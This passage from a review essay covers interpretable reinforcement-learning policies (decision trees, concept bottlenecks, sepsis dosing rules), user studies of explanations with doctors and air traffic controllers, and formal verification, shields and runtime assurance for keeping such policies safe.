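Near the bottom of the valley ($p=-0.5$), a car rolling left at 0.02 gets scores of 0.71, −0.98 and 0.27, so it pushes left. If it rolls right at the same speed, the scores are −0.53, −0.08 and 0.60, so it pushes right. Under this formula, the car mostly pushes the way it is already moving, but a reader has to do arithmetic to discover this. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) includes a tree for a similar task that gives this rule almost directly.

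A *concept bottleneck* keeps the neural network but makes it output answers to named yes-or-no questions before it acts. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a person can correct a wrong answer, and the policy will then act on the correction. In their experiments, a second network turns the answers into an action. With three questions, this network is easy to check, because anyone could list its action for each of the eight combinations of answers. Their version of the video game Pong uses 57 questions, which allow more than $10^{17}$ combinations, although play would reach only a small fraction of them.

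The named answers may also carry hidden information. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that a unit trained to predict one concept can also encode other facts. For example, a unit for "low blood pressure" might output 0.93 for younger patients and 0.97 for older ones, and the next network could use the difference. Rounding each answer to yes or no reduces the amount of extra information it can carry.

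### How VIPER turns a network into a tree

The best-known way to get a tree is to copy a network that already works. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced VIPER, which does this in five steps:

1. Train a neural network by ordinary RL. It provides a good action for each state and a value $Q$ for every action.
2. Let the network act, record the states it meets and the actions it takes, and fit a first tree to them.
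3. Let the tree act. It will make mistakes and reach states that the network would have avoided.
4. Ask the network what it would have done in each of those states, and add its answers to the data.
5. Fit a new tree to all the data so far, with more weight on states where a mistake would cost most. Then return to step 3.

After a set number of rounds (80 for Pong), VIPER keeps the best tree. The third step addresses distribution shift by training the tree to recover from its own errors. Kohler and colleagues compared about 40,000 policies copied from networks and found that those trained only on states the network had visited performed worse.

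The weight in step 5 is the gap between the value of the network's choice and the value of the worst action:

$$w(s) = V(s) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

Suppose the two possible doses in one state have values of 0.90 and 0.88. The state's weight is the difference, 0.02, which is small because either dose will do. In another state the values are 0.90 and 0.20, so the weight is 0.70. VIPER draws its training examples in proportion to these weights, so the second state appears 35 times as often as the first if the tree reaches both equally often. A small tree has room for only a few tests, and the weighting makes training more likely to use them on states where the choice of dose matters.

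Choosing the policy that disagrees with the network least often can mean choosing one that performs worse. Bastani and colleagues construct a task in which one policy disagrees with the network at a single step and earns nothing, while another disagrees at nearly every step and earns almost the full reward.

The weights made the trees much smaller. In Pong, VIPER needed 769 nodes (questions and leaves together) for a perfect score, while ordinary imitation needed 7,967. In cart-pole, where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright, a single question was enough.

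The team also trained a tree of 31 nodes for a simplified Pong, and it played perfectly in 50 test games. They then ran a solver, a program that searches for a case that breaks a stated requirement, and found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss when the ball started near the edge. The team traced the fault to one group of states, added a question at the top of the tree to handle it, and proved that the repaired tree never loses the simplified game. A network would be hard to repair by hand like this, because no single weight corresponds to one situation. But even with a tree this small, the team found the fault by using software rather than by reading the rules.

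### Trees trained without a teacher

A small decision tree trained to imitate a network may use its few splits to copy actions that don't affect the reward. Xiong and colleagues note that the best small tree may act quite differently from the best network, so newer methods often train the tree directly.

Training a decision tree directly with RL is difficult because RL usually improves a network by changing its weights slightly, and the answer to a yes-or-no question can't change slightly. SYMPOL, the method in Marton's paper, uses yes-or-no questions when the tree acts but calculates the adjustments as if each answer could change gradually. A neural network estimates values during training, but only the tree chooses actions. The finished trees had about 50 nodes on average. On Pendulum, where the task is to swing a pendulum upright, SYMPOL scored −323. A tree copied from a neural network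 scored −854, although the network had scored −191.

SPOT instead searches for the best tree of a fixed size, uses the current value estimates to improve it, and repeats. With three questions per decision and an hour of computing, its normalised scores ranged from about 1.00 on two wireless-network tasks to about −1.01 on a version of tic-tac-toe. Some low scores are due more to a failed search than to the limits of small trees. On a task called firewire, for example, SPOT scored −0.01 starting from scratch and 0.64 starting from another method's tree of the same depth.

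Policies written as programs also trade strength for readability. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026) trains programs to schedule jobs and finds in theory that programs with more nested levels make stronger policies. Its experiments stop at four levels because large programs are hard to understand.

Marton and colleagues also give one of the best demonstrations of how reading a policy can reveal a flaw. They trained a tree to cross a small grid, avoid lava and reach a goal that was always in the same corner. It succeeded every time, but the tree had only learned rules for following the wall and avoiding lava, and none for finding the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck. After they retrained it with random positions, the new tree included rules for finding the goal. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had the same kind of failure, but here the researchers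 could see it in the policy before they designed a test for it.

### Delphi's rules for sepsis

Medical policies are seldom as simple as a decision tree for a grid world. In *Delphi* (2026), Tao, Qin and colleagues described a sepsis policy that combines written rules with a neural network. Some of the rules come from treatment guidelines, and the others come from patterns in a trained network's choices. The team discarded any pattern with a frequency below 0.03, so the network may face some rare conditions with no rule to guide it.

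The rules themselves are short. The paper's example has two conditions: if mean blood pressure is low and lactate is high, recommend a medium dose of vasopressor. Delphi scores how well a patient fits each condition. For a patient with a blood pressure of 55 and a lactate of 3.8, the scores are 0.9 and 0.7, and their product is 0.63. Delphi multiplies this by its learned confidence in the rule, 0.8, to get a support of 0.504. (Without the rounding of the first two scores, it would be 0.46.)

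Any doctor could follow that calculation, but it doesn't determine the dose. Another formula combines the rules' support with the network's values, in a balance that changes with the patient, so a doctor who knew every rule still could not predict Delphi's advice. The main text also doesn't give the number of rules. Delphi is therefore a partly readable policy with a post-hoc explanation, which a language model writes after the recommendation is made.

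Tao and colleagues tested Delphi on 4,189 past stays. It scored 1.47 by weighted importance sampling, well above the AI Clinician's 0.94. But when they averaged the estimate over repeated random resamples of the patients, Delphi fell to 0.78 and a version of the AI Clinician scored 0.87. Such a large drop suggests that a few patients strongly influenced the first figure. The results table omits effective sample sizes, which would help show whether they did.

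Eight intensive-care physicians also rated treatment decisions for 50 past patients without being told whether Delphi or the original doctors had made them. They would have adopted 83.75% of Delphi's decisions and 78% of the doctors'. On a seven-point scale, they gave Delphi 5.40 for understandability and the doctors 4.96. They spent 12.1 seconds on each of Delphi's suggestions and 4.2 seconds on each of the doctors'. Tao and colleagues take the extra time as a sign of reflection, but Delphi's explanations may simply have taken longer to read.

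The physicians' most common reason for rejecting advice was that Delphi had left out a key factor (30%), followed by a plan that seemed too simple (25%) and an unclear explanation (20%). The first two are complaints about the treatment, so explaining the same rules more clearly would not address them. As with GLUCOSE, no patient received the recommended treatment.

### Does readability cost performance?

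The answer depends heavily on the task and the size of the policy. Scores in this table can be compared only within a row, because the studies used different networks and sometimes different versions of a game.

| Task | Study | Size of tree | Tree | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Marton and colleagues | about 50 nodes on average | 500 | 500 |
| Grid with lava | Marton and colleagues | about 50 nodes on average | 0.95 | 0.76 |
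| Pong | Bastani and colleagues | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Lunar Lander | Marton and colleagues | about 50 nodes on average | −57 | 241 |
| Lunar Lander | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 233 | 149 |
| Walking robot | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 1,815 | 3,917 |
| Running robot | Ringer and Tokic | up to 1,024 leaves | 5,023 | 8,898 |
| Running robot | Bastani and colleagues | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |

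In the first three rows, the readable policies performed no worse, and on the grid the tree performed better. On the robots in Ringer and Tokic (2026), *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, trees with up to 1,024 leaves scored only about half as much as the networks. VIPER's tree scored 96% as much as its network on the running robot, but the tree had 9,757 nodes and the network it copied was much weaker.

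Lunar Lander, in which a spacecraft has to touch down gently, shows how much a tree's size can matter. Marton's small tree scored far below the 200 that counts as a solution. Ringer and Tokic's larger tree beat the network it had learned from, but that network was poor, and the tree only roughly matched Marton's better network.

Ringer and Tokic then removed branches from trees step by step. On a version of Lunar Lander with continuous controls, one tree scored 237 with 1,024 leaves, 138 with 116 and 206 with 32. These averages are noisy, but a 32-leaf tree has only 63 nodes, not many more than the average for Marton's trees. Some of the small tree's failure may therefore come from how it was trained rather than from its size.

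Their best pruning method has a drawback for safety. It removes the branches that the policy uses least, then checks that the average reward has not fallen too far. Removing a branch for an emergency that affects one patient in 10,000 would hardly change the average, so the check might allow it.

Concept bottlenecks can also reduce performance. Raman's cart-pole policy could score at most 38 out of 100 with two concepts. It scored 77 with three concepts that the network predicted correctly 95% of the time. Kohler and colleagues found that no form of policy was best on every task. A small network gave the best balance of size and score on Lunar Lander, and a tree gave the best balance on Pong. None of their compact policies solved Seaquest, a game with 180 measurements in each state.

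A hospital can't learn from games how much performance it would lose by using a readable policy on its own patients. Rudin claims that simple models often match complex ones on data in tables, which gives some reason for optimism because patient charts are such data. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) tested decision trees that recommend the treatment doctors most often give to similar patients. For sepsis, the tree policy had an estimated value of 74.1, compared with 71.6 for the doctors and between 67.3 and 89.3 for four policies trained by RL.

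The RL policies' apparent advantage over the tree is unreliable, because a policy that chose treatments at random scored 97.9 with an effective sample of only 1.6 patients. The RL policies had effective samples of 2 to 19, and the tree had 64. We therefore cannot tell from these records whether the tree gave up any performance. We can use them to measure how well a tree predicts what doctors do, and on that task the trees gave up little or no predictive performance. On a scale where 100 is perfect, they scored 86.8 for sepsis, against 88.1 for a neural network, and 94.9 for rheumatoid arthritis, against 91.8.

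### When is a tree too big to read?

A balanced tree with 1,024 leaves reaches each decision in ten questions. A doctor could check all ten for one patient, which may be all the doctor needs. A certifier would want to know everything the tree might do, and reading every leaf at 30 seconds each would take more than eight hours, even before considering how the decisions combine over a whole hospital stay. Kohler and colleagues measure these two kinds of reading separately and find that trees are quicker to follow for a single decision, but a compact network can be shorter to read in full.

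*Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) similarly criticizes VIPER's large trees because people can't work through them, even though a computer can always list the rules behind an action. That seems right for trees with hundreds of leaves, although software may still be able to verify them much more easily than a network. Nobody knows exactly how large a tree can be before people can no longer read it. Ringer and Tokic admit that the number of leaves is only a rough measure of readability and that studies with real readers are still needed.

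People can also misread a small tree. Xiong and colleagues describe one of the tiger's rules as moving up when it is below its prey, but the tree checks only whether the tiger's own height is at most 0.4. A tiger one row above an antelope in the bottom row would apparently still move up, away from its prey.

A short tree is also of little use if its questions mean nothing to the reader. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) gives a formula for the game Ms. Pac-Man that adds up eight numbered features, with a weight of −0.0083 on feature 5. *Prism* (2026) describes a Go-playing agent that lost no measurable strength when it had to choose its moves through a set of learned concepts. Replacing the moves for its most important concept, C16, with random ones cut the agent's win rate against a standard Go program from 100% to 51.8%, but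 a player can't tell from the label what C16 is.

The AI Clinician's patient clusters have the same problem. Anyone could look up the dose for cluster 412, but Tao and colleagues object that the clusters have no clear clinical meaning, so a doctor still can't tell why a patient belongs in that one.

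## Do explanations of an opaque policy help the people who use it?

A hospital can ask for a post-hoc explanation if it finds readable policies too weak for its task, or if it buys a neural network it did not help design. Researchers have invented many kinds (*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* reviews more than 250 papers), which differ mainly in the question they answer.

Suppose a network reads the chart of a patient whose mean blood pressure is 58 and recommends raising the vasopressor dose. It gives raising the dose a value of 71 and leaving it alone a value of 65, so raising leads by 6 points. (These numbers are invented.) An explanation could answer any of four questions:

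- Which inputs mattered? Software resets each chart entry to a typical value and recalculates the lead. With blood pressure at 75, the lead of 6 becomes a deficit of 3. With a typical lactate, it only falls to 4. Blood pressure therefore goes to the top of the list. For a policy that reads images, the same idea produces a *saliency map*, which highlights the parts of the picture that most affect the choice.
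- What would have changed the action? Software looks for a small change to the chart that reverses the choice, and reports that the network would have left the dose alone if blood pressure had been 70. This is a *counterfactual* explanation.
- What outcome does the policy expect? Software splits each value by the source of the reward. Raising the dose gets 65 points from survival and 6 from short-term improvement, while leaving it alone gets 63 and 2.
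- How does the policy behave overall? Software searches thousands of past stays for the twenty decisions where the choice of dose made the most difference to the predicted result, and shows them to a doctor.

The third explanation is the most informative here because it shows that four of the six points come from short-term improvement, which the list of inputs would not. A doctor who cares mostly about survival therefore has a reason to doubt the advice.

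### Is the explanation true to the policy?

A counterfactual is the easiest of the four to check, because anyone can enter a blood pressure of 70 and run the network again. But it covers only one decision, and a real patient with a pressure of 70 would probably also have a different lactate. The expected outcome is also faithful if the network always picks the dose with the highest value, but the prediction itself may be bad, like the inflated values in Rhee's stroke study.

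Lists of influential inputs and saliency maps are harder to check, and people have drawn many conclusions from them with little testing. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on saliency maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

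They then tested some claims of this sort by changing the games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and good agents often open a tunnel through the wall. The saliency map highlights the area around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. When the researchers moved or mirrored the bricks, the tunnel was still there but the highlighting changed, so the highlighting depended partly on the tunnel's position.

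In another game, Amidar, the map highlighted the displayed score. The researchers replaced the score with random numbers, froze it, reset it from time to time or made it count down. The agent played worse by differing amounts, but the highlighting stayed much the same. Measurements also showed almost no relationship between an enemy's distance and how strongly the map highlighted it, although the map had seemed to highlight enemies more as they came closer.

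Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses but cannot confirm them. Their experiments show that people can't safely infer from the highlighted pixels that an agent is aiming or avoiding, but not that the maps misidentify which pixels affect the network.

Later research, mostly on image classifiers, has also questioned the maps themselves. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, reviews this work. Some methods produce maps that hardly change when researchers alter the network's parameters, so those maps can't be describing what the network learned. In another test, researchers removed the features that a method ranked highest and retrained the network. Several methods did little better than a random ranking.

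The tests also have weaknesses. A common test deletes inputs in order of supposed importance and measures how fast the output changes, but the result depends on what replaces the deleted inputs. If the test replaced blood pressure with zero, the dosing network would receive a value that no living patient has, and its response would be weak evidence of how it doses real patients.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2025) has a similar problem. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque trained an agent to steer one simulated aircraft around a circular no-fly zone, then calculated how sensitive its value estimates were to each input. When the aircraft was near the zone, the estimates were most sensitive to the zone's coordinates, which they took as a sign that the agent was prioritising safety. But in the task they describe, the zone never moves, so the network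 had no chance to learn what different coordinates would mean, and its sensitivity to them is hard to interpret. No air traffic controllers took part in the study.

### What people conclude from an explanation

A faithful explanation can still mislead its reader. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, trained four agents to play Ms. Pacman, each with a different reward: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life quickly. They showed 100 people explanations of the agents' decisions and asked which of the four goals each agent was pursuing, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

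| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% |
| Rewards expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Description of the next action | 28.7% |
| Saliency map | 22.5% |

The two forward-looking explanations worked best, which makes sense because a goal shows itself over many steps. The forecast of rewards helped mainly with the agent whose goal was to die, because only that agent's forecast included negative numbers. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

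People were also poor judges of their own understanding. Among answers based on the next action, those marked "very confident" were right only 20.8% of the time. People's ratings of how well they had understood an explanation did not predict their accuracy either. The participants were members of the public who spent about 14 minutes on the survey, and some said the instructions confused them, so trained engineers might do better. Even so, the task is close to one a certifier would care about, noticing that an agent has learned the wrong goal.

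Explanations have helped more when people had to predict specific events. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants correctly answered more questions about the behavior of a team of agents when the explanation covered how the agents' tasks depended on each other and which events were uncertain.

### Doctors with dosing advice

The most relevant experiment for hospitals used the AI Clinician. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive care doctors to use a computer to prescribe fluid and vasopressor for 16 patients each. The doctors saw only the chart for some patients, and for others they also saw either what other doctors had prescribed, the AI's recommended doses, or those doses with a list of the inputs that had influenced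 them.

Adding an explanation to the AI's advice made no noticeable difference to the doses doctors chose. The advice changed the average fluid dose by 90 millilitres an hour without an explanation and by 85 with one, and it changed the vasopressor dose by 0.05 micrograms per kilogram per minute in both cases. Doctors who rated the explanations as useful did not follow the explained advice more closely than those who didn't. Some doctors remarked that the listed inputs made no physiological sense.

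This is good evidence that a simple list of inputs doesn't make doctors more likely to take advice. It doesn't show whether the list improves their decisions, because nobody knows the right doses for these patients. A good explanation should make doctors follow good advice more and bad advice less, and those effects could cancel out in an average.

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), the same group then tested how doctors respond to bad advice. They put 38 doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each doctor treated six patients with sepsis, first alone and then with advice on a large screen. The researchers had written the advice, and in two of the six cases it was dangerously wrong. Four explanations appeared beside the advice: how much better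 the recommended dose was than the alternatives, the predicted change in mortality, the five most influential inputs, and the three most influential patients from the training data.

Doctors said they would stop the machine from giving the recommended dose automatically for 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. Including cases where they asked for a senior opinion raises the figure for unsafe recommendations to 92%. Human oversight caught most of the errors, but about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations would have gone ahead if nobody had called a senior colleague. The errors were deliberately extreme, and doctors would probably miss a larger share of subtle errors.

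Where doctors looked gives some evidence of whether the explanations helped them catch the errors. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) reports data from the half of the doctors whose glasses successfully tracked their eyes. They looked at the AI screen an average of 962 times in unsafe cases and 704 times in safe ones, and nearly all of the extra looks were at the recommendation. They looked at each explanation about 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, but the study was too small to confirm or rule out a difference. Doctors also didn't go back to the chart or monitor to find out why the advice looked odd. They seem to have recognised a bad dose from what they already knew.

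The design was not a fair test of whether explanations can help doctors avoid following bad advice. The explanations for a given patient were the same whether the advice was safe or unsafe, so they contained no clue to the error, and there was no comparison group without explanations. As in the 2023 experiment, the explanations that doctors called useful were not the ones they looked at most.

### Simpler advice, more thought

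A larger experiment suggests that advice can help even when it is often wrong and comes without reasons. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, randomly assigned 228 American critical care physicians to one of three kinds of advice on difficult sepsis cases. The advice came from a model that compares similar past patients and does not use RL. Five experts rated every possible treatment beforehand, so this study could measure the quality of decisions as well as the influence of the advice.

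The physicians chose one of the best treatments 47.1% of the time without advice, 56.3% when shown a single recommended treatment, 47.9% when shown two or three options to consider, and 42.9% when shown options to avoid. They did significantly better with the single recommendation than with the options to avoid, but no format was significantly better than no advice.

Physicians who always followed the single recommendation would have chosen a best treatment only 31.8% of the time. Many physicians instead moved to a neighbouring treatment, for example by accepting the advice on fluid but changing the vasopressor. One wrote that it felt as if "someone else was watching over me". Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a simple recommendation leaves doctors free to think about the patient, while a more complicated display distracts them. If they are right, every explanation added to the screen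 takes some attention away from the patient, but this is an inference, because they compared formats of advice and did not test explanations.

The kind of decision may also matter. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, an earlier sepsis study by some of the same researchers, clinicians resented AI input on routine choices. They were more receptive when they already saw several reasonable options, and many reconsidered after learning that their peers agreed on a different treatment.

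### Air traffic controllers

Air traffic control resembles a military setting more closely than a hospital does, because decisions come quickly and involve many moving objects. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two agents direct simulated traffic. Neither agent was trained with RL. One, Hawk, follows rules, and the other, Falcon, calculates the most efficient set of plans for all the aircraft together. For each aircraft, the display marked the other traffic the agent was taking into account, and Falcon's display also drew its plans.

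The controllers used the display to find faults. They saw that Hawk was treating one aircraft as a risk because a faster one was behind it. The gap was closing at only 12 knots, which they called "basically nothing". Another time, they could not work out why Hawk kept steering an aircraft that could have gone back to its own navigation.

Seeing how an agent worked did not make the controllers trust it. They judged both agents by the standards of good controlling, often found them lacking, and grew more negative each time an agent repeated a mistake. Trust should fall when an agent performs badly, and this calibration came as much from watching the agent's behaviour over time as from the display. The findings are preliminary, and an accurate list of relevant aircraft may be harder to produce for a neural network than for a set of rules.

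### Reading the network's internal activity

All the methods above examine a network through its inputs and outputs. Some researchers instead try to interpret its internal activity, and their clearest success with RL is in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Playing well requires planning, because boxes can't be pulled and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

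*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without an explicit model of how the puzzle responds to moves. Its behaviour suggested that it planned ahead, but a network could also play well by reacting to familiar patterns. The researchers settled the question in three steps:

1. They worked out which concepts a planner would need, such as the direction in which it will later push a box off a particular square.
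2. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple formula that tries to read a concept from the network's activity. The probes could read pushes that the agent had not yet made.
3. They altered the activity that represented the plan, and the agent's behaviour changed as expected.

The third step is essential because a probe can find information that the network never uses. Atrey and colleagues had found that most claims about saliency maps lacked this kind of test. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) went further and examined the weights that build up these plans inside a Sokoban network.

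A similar reading of a dosing policy would be valuable to a doctor who has to take over from it. But the Sokoban researchers knew what a plan in the game should look like and could check it against the moves that followed. How a network would represent a plan for treating sepsis is much less clear, because the later doses depend on how the patient responds. Probes also detect only the concepts that researchers think to look for.

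Even a perfectly accurate explanation of a policy would have to make sense to a busy person. Falcon calculates its plans explicitly, so its display showed controllers its actual plans, but one controller still said "it is a lot to interpret". These interpretability methods are research tools for specialists, and no clinician or commander could use them yet.

### What explanations are good for

The best-supported use of explanations is to help people find faults in a policy before anyone relies on it. In a 2021 experiment with the game Space Invaders, researchers prevented the agent from seeing its own ship's position. When people saw how a scene would have to change for the agent to act differently, the share who identified the flaw rose from 57% to 90%, according to Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*.

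Rachum's group proposes to score explanation methods by whether they help repair a broken agent. An AI coding agent would receive an RL system with a hidden fault, such as a temperature sensor that reads 5 degrees too high or a discount factor of 0.3 where it should be 0.99. It would use one explanation method to investigate, then submit a fix, and the method's score would be how well the repaired system performs. Another coding agent would attempt the same repair without an explanation method. This comparison is needed because a capable engineer might find many of these faults by reading the code. The proposal has no results yet.

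Developers can use even an unreliable explanation, because they have time to check it. If a saliency map suggests that an agent relies on the score, they can change the score and see whether the agent behaves differently. If the explanation turns out to be wrong, they lose an afternoon. A doctor at the bedside can't test an explanation by experimenting on the patient.

Explanations have a weaker record at helping people rely on a policy the right amount. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) lists saliency maps and short texts among the explanations suited to end users, but the experiments with doctors give little support for showing them lists of influential inputs. Telling doctors where the policy tends to fail may help more. The model in the 2026 sepsis experiment looked better than doctors on past records overall, but not for patients with abnormal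 results in many organ systems. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest marking such cases on the screen. This kind of warning is based on the policy's track record, so nobody needs to know how the network reached its answer.

An explanation can also satisfy a legal rule without achieving the rule's purpose. A counterfactual explanation fits what the EU's Court of Justice suggested for credit scores. The US exempts software whose advice clinicians can independently review, on the assumption that clinicians who can see the basis for a recommendation will use it to check the advice. The dosing experiments found no sign that they do. A defendant or taxpayer has more time and a stronger motive to study an explanation than a doctor on a ward round, and might well use it to find a false entry in the record, but none of these experiments tested that.

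## Can safe behaviour be proved or enforced from outside?

An explanation helps only if somebody notices the fault it reveals. A certifier might therefore prefer a guarantee that holds even if nobody understands the policy. Engineers can calculate in advance what a policy will do in a mathematical model of its surroundings, or add a separate component that overrules the policy when it gets too close to a safety limit.

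### Every course an illness can take

Testing a policy means running it many times and counting the failures, whereas *probabilistic model checking* calculates the probability of an event over all possible runs. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) introduces the method with a toy model of sepsis that has four states: a starting state, a middle state, survival and death. The doctor can begin with either of two treatments. After the first, the patient survives with probability 0.3 and otherwise moves to the middle state. After the second, the patient moves to the middle state with probability 0.4 and otherwise dies. From the middle state, the patient survives with probability 0.8.

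The software works backwards from the end. The middle state is worth 0.8, so the chances of survival are:

$$\text{first treatment: } 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.86 \qquad \text{second treatment: } 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

No policy can do better than 0.86 or worse than 0.32 in this model, including policies nobody has trained yet. These figures have no margin of error, whereas a test on 1,000 simulated patients would estimate the 0.86 to within about two percentage points. The software can also calculate probabilities that depend on the order of events, such as the best chance of surviving without passing through severe organ failure.

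A *shield* uses the same numbers to override a policy. If the hospital requires at least a 0.5 chance of survival, the shield allows the first treatment and blocks the second. A neural network that selected the second would have to give the first instead. The shield checks only the patient's state and the proposed action, so it works with any policy, readable or not.

### A perfect score on the full sepsis model

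Gross then analysed a much larger model, ICU-Sepsis, which Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) built from the records of about 17,000 patients. It copies the AI Clinician's patient clusters and 25 dose combinations. Under any policy, the probability of survival in Gross's 717-state version is between 0.633 and 0.8751, and at least 52.7% of patients pass through a state of low blood pressure.

Gross also trained a neural network on this model, and the software calculated its survival rate as 0.8751, the maximum. An ordinary evaluation would have stopped there, but Gross then removed the network's inputs one at a time and recalculated survival. Removing the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours lowered survival the most. A second method, which shuffles an input's values, ranked that input first in 93.4% of states. Gross suspects that the policy mostly continues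 or adjusts the last dose and takes little account of the patient's condition.

The proof is still correct, because the policy does achieve the best possible survival in the model. But a hospital with different dosing habits might give the same dose to sicker or healthier patients. The dose, which is the policy's main indicator of how ill a patient is, would then be misleading, and the survival figure would not reveal the problem.

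The way Gross trained the network may explain part of the result. The network first copied the optimal actions that the software had calculated. It then practised for 25,000 episodes with a shield that replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. It therefore never saw the consequences of a mistake, and any clue that reproduced the right answers would do. Its perfect score shows mainly that the copying worked. (The best algorithms that Choudhary and colleagues trained from scratch reached 0.86.)

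The coarse states may explain some of the rest. The network receives each cluster as one fixed list of 47 averages, so it only ever processes about 700 different charts. An input that differs from cluster to cluster can identify the cluster, and the previous fluid dose may just be a convenient way to do this. Removing an input also gives the network charts unlike any it trained on, a weakness shared by many tests of saliency maps. Training the same network on individual patients' charts, without the calculated answers, would help to show whether the reliance is real.

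A bigger problem is that a reckless dose has the same result in the model as an average one. Choudhary and colleagues report that choosing doses at random gives a survival rate of 0.78, the same as their estimate for the doctors' policy. The records contain few bad treatments, and the model replaces any dose that doctors rarely gave in a state with a random choice among the more common ones. No proof based on this model can therefore show that a policy avoids reckless doses.

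Even the upper bound depends on a design choice. ICU-Sepsis counts a dose as usable in a state if it occurs there more than 20 times. With the AI Clinician's original threshold of 5, the best possible survival rises from 0.88 to 0.96, which Choudhary and colleagues consider unreasonably high. They suspect the optimal policy exploits rare doses that happened to precede good outcomes. The software would prove 0.96 just as rigorously as 0.88. Both papers say nobody should use the benchmark to guide treatment.

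### What a shield guarantees

Shields work best when some states must never occur and the model shows which actions could lead to them. The shield blocks those actions, and the system stays safe whatever the policy proposes. But every treatment for sepsis carries some risk of death, so a medical shield has to allow some risk.

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that standard shields, which limit the risk at each step separately, do not guarantee any overall level of safety. Suppose a shield allows any dose with a risk of death of up to 5%, assuming the best possible care afterwards. A policy could take a new 5% risk at each of the 18 steps in a three-day stay, and 60% of its patients would die.

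In *RECREG*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) solve this by dividing a total risk budget among the steps. A budget of 5% over 18 steps allows a risk of about 0.28% at each step. If a backup policy can keep the risk within the budget from the start, the guarantee holds for any policy the shield supervises. An equal split is usually too cautious, so they also describe ways to carry unused risk forward.

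A shield must sometimes block policies that meet the safety limit, as Heck and colleagues prove with a small example. A coin toss sends a drone down one of two routes, and on each route the policy can either fly safely or crash. The rules allow a crash rate of at most 50%, so a policy that crashes only on the left route meets the limit, as does one that crashes only on the right. But the shield's decision depends only on the route the drone is on. To permit both policies, it would have to allow the crash on both routes, which would also permit a policy that always crashes. It must therefore block at least one of the two policies that meet the limit.

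All of this assumes that the model's probabilities are right. Suppose the 80% survival rate in the toy model came from a sample in which 16 of 20 patients survived. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.56 to 0.94, so the first treatment's chance of survival could be as low as 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.56 = 0.69. With a floor of 0.8, a shield that uses the 80% estimate would allow that treatment, but one that uses the bottom of the interval would block it.

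*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds shields of the more careful kind and proves that they keep to the limit with a stated level of confidence. In the team's simulated games, shields based on plain estimates often broke the limit when data were scarce. The careful shields kept to it, but the agent earned somewhat less reward, and with very little data the team sometimes could not build a shield. They drew up to 20,000 samples of each action in each state, whereas ICU-Sepsis may have little more than 20. They also had to assume either that they knew which transitions were possible or that no transition was rarer than a set minimum, because data alone cannot show that a transition is impossible.

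A shield can also account for an opponent. In a grid game in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the shield assumes that a pursuer will always make the worst possible move for the agent. This is safer than guessing the pursuer's habits, but it covers only moves included in the model. An air force could not rely on it against a missile that the model left out. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) states more generally that there is no guarantee if the environment does not conform to the shield's assumptions.

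### A monitor and a trusted backup

*Runtime assurance*, the general design behind the X-62A's safety trips, usually needs a simpler model. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the classic version, the Simplex architecture. A high-performance but not fully verified controller flies the aircraft. When a monitor detects an approaching limit, a switch hands control to a simple, verified backup. In the F-16's ground-collision system, the backup is a single roll-and-pull-up manoeuvre. The Boeing 777 runs a complex controller alongside a simpler one based on the control laws of the older 747, according to *Certified Control* (2021).

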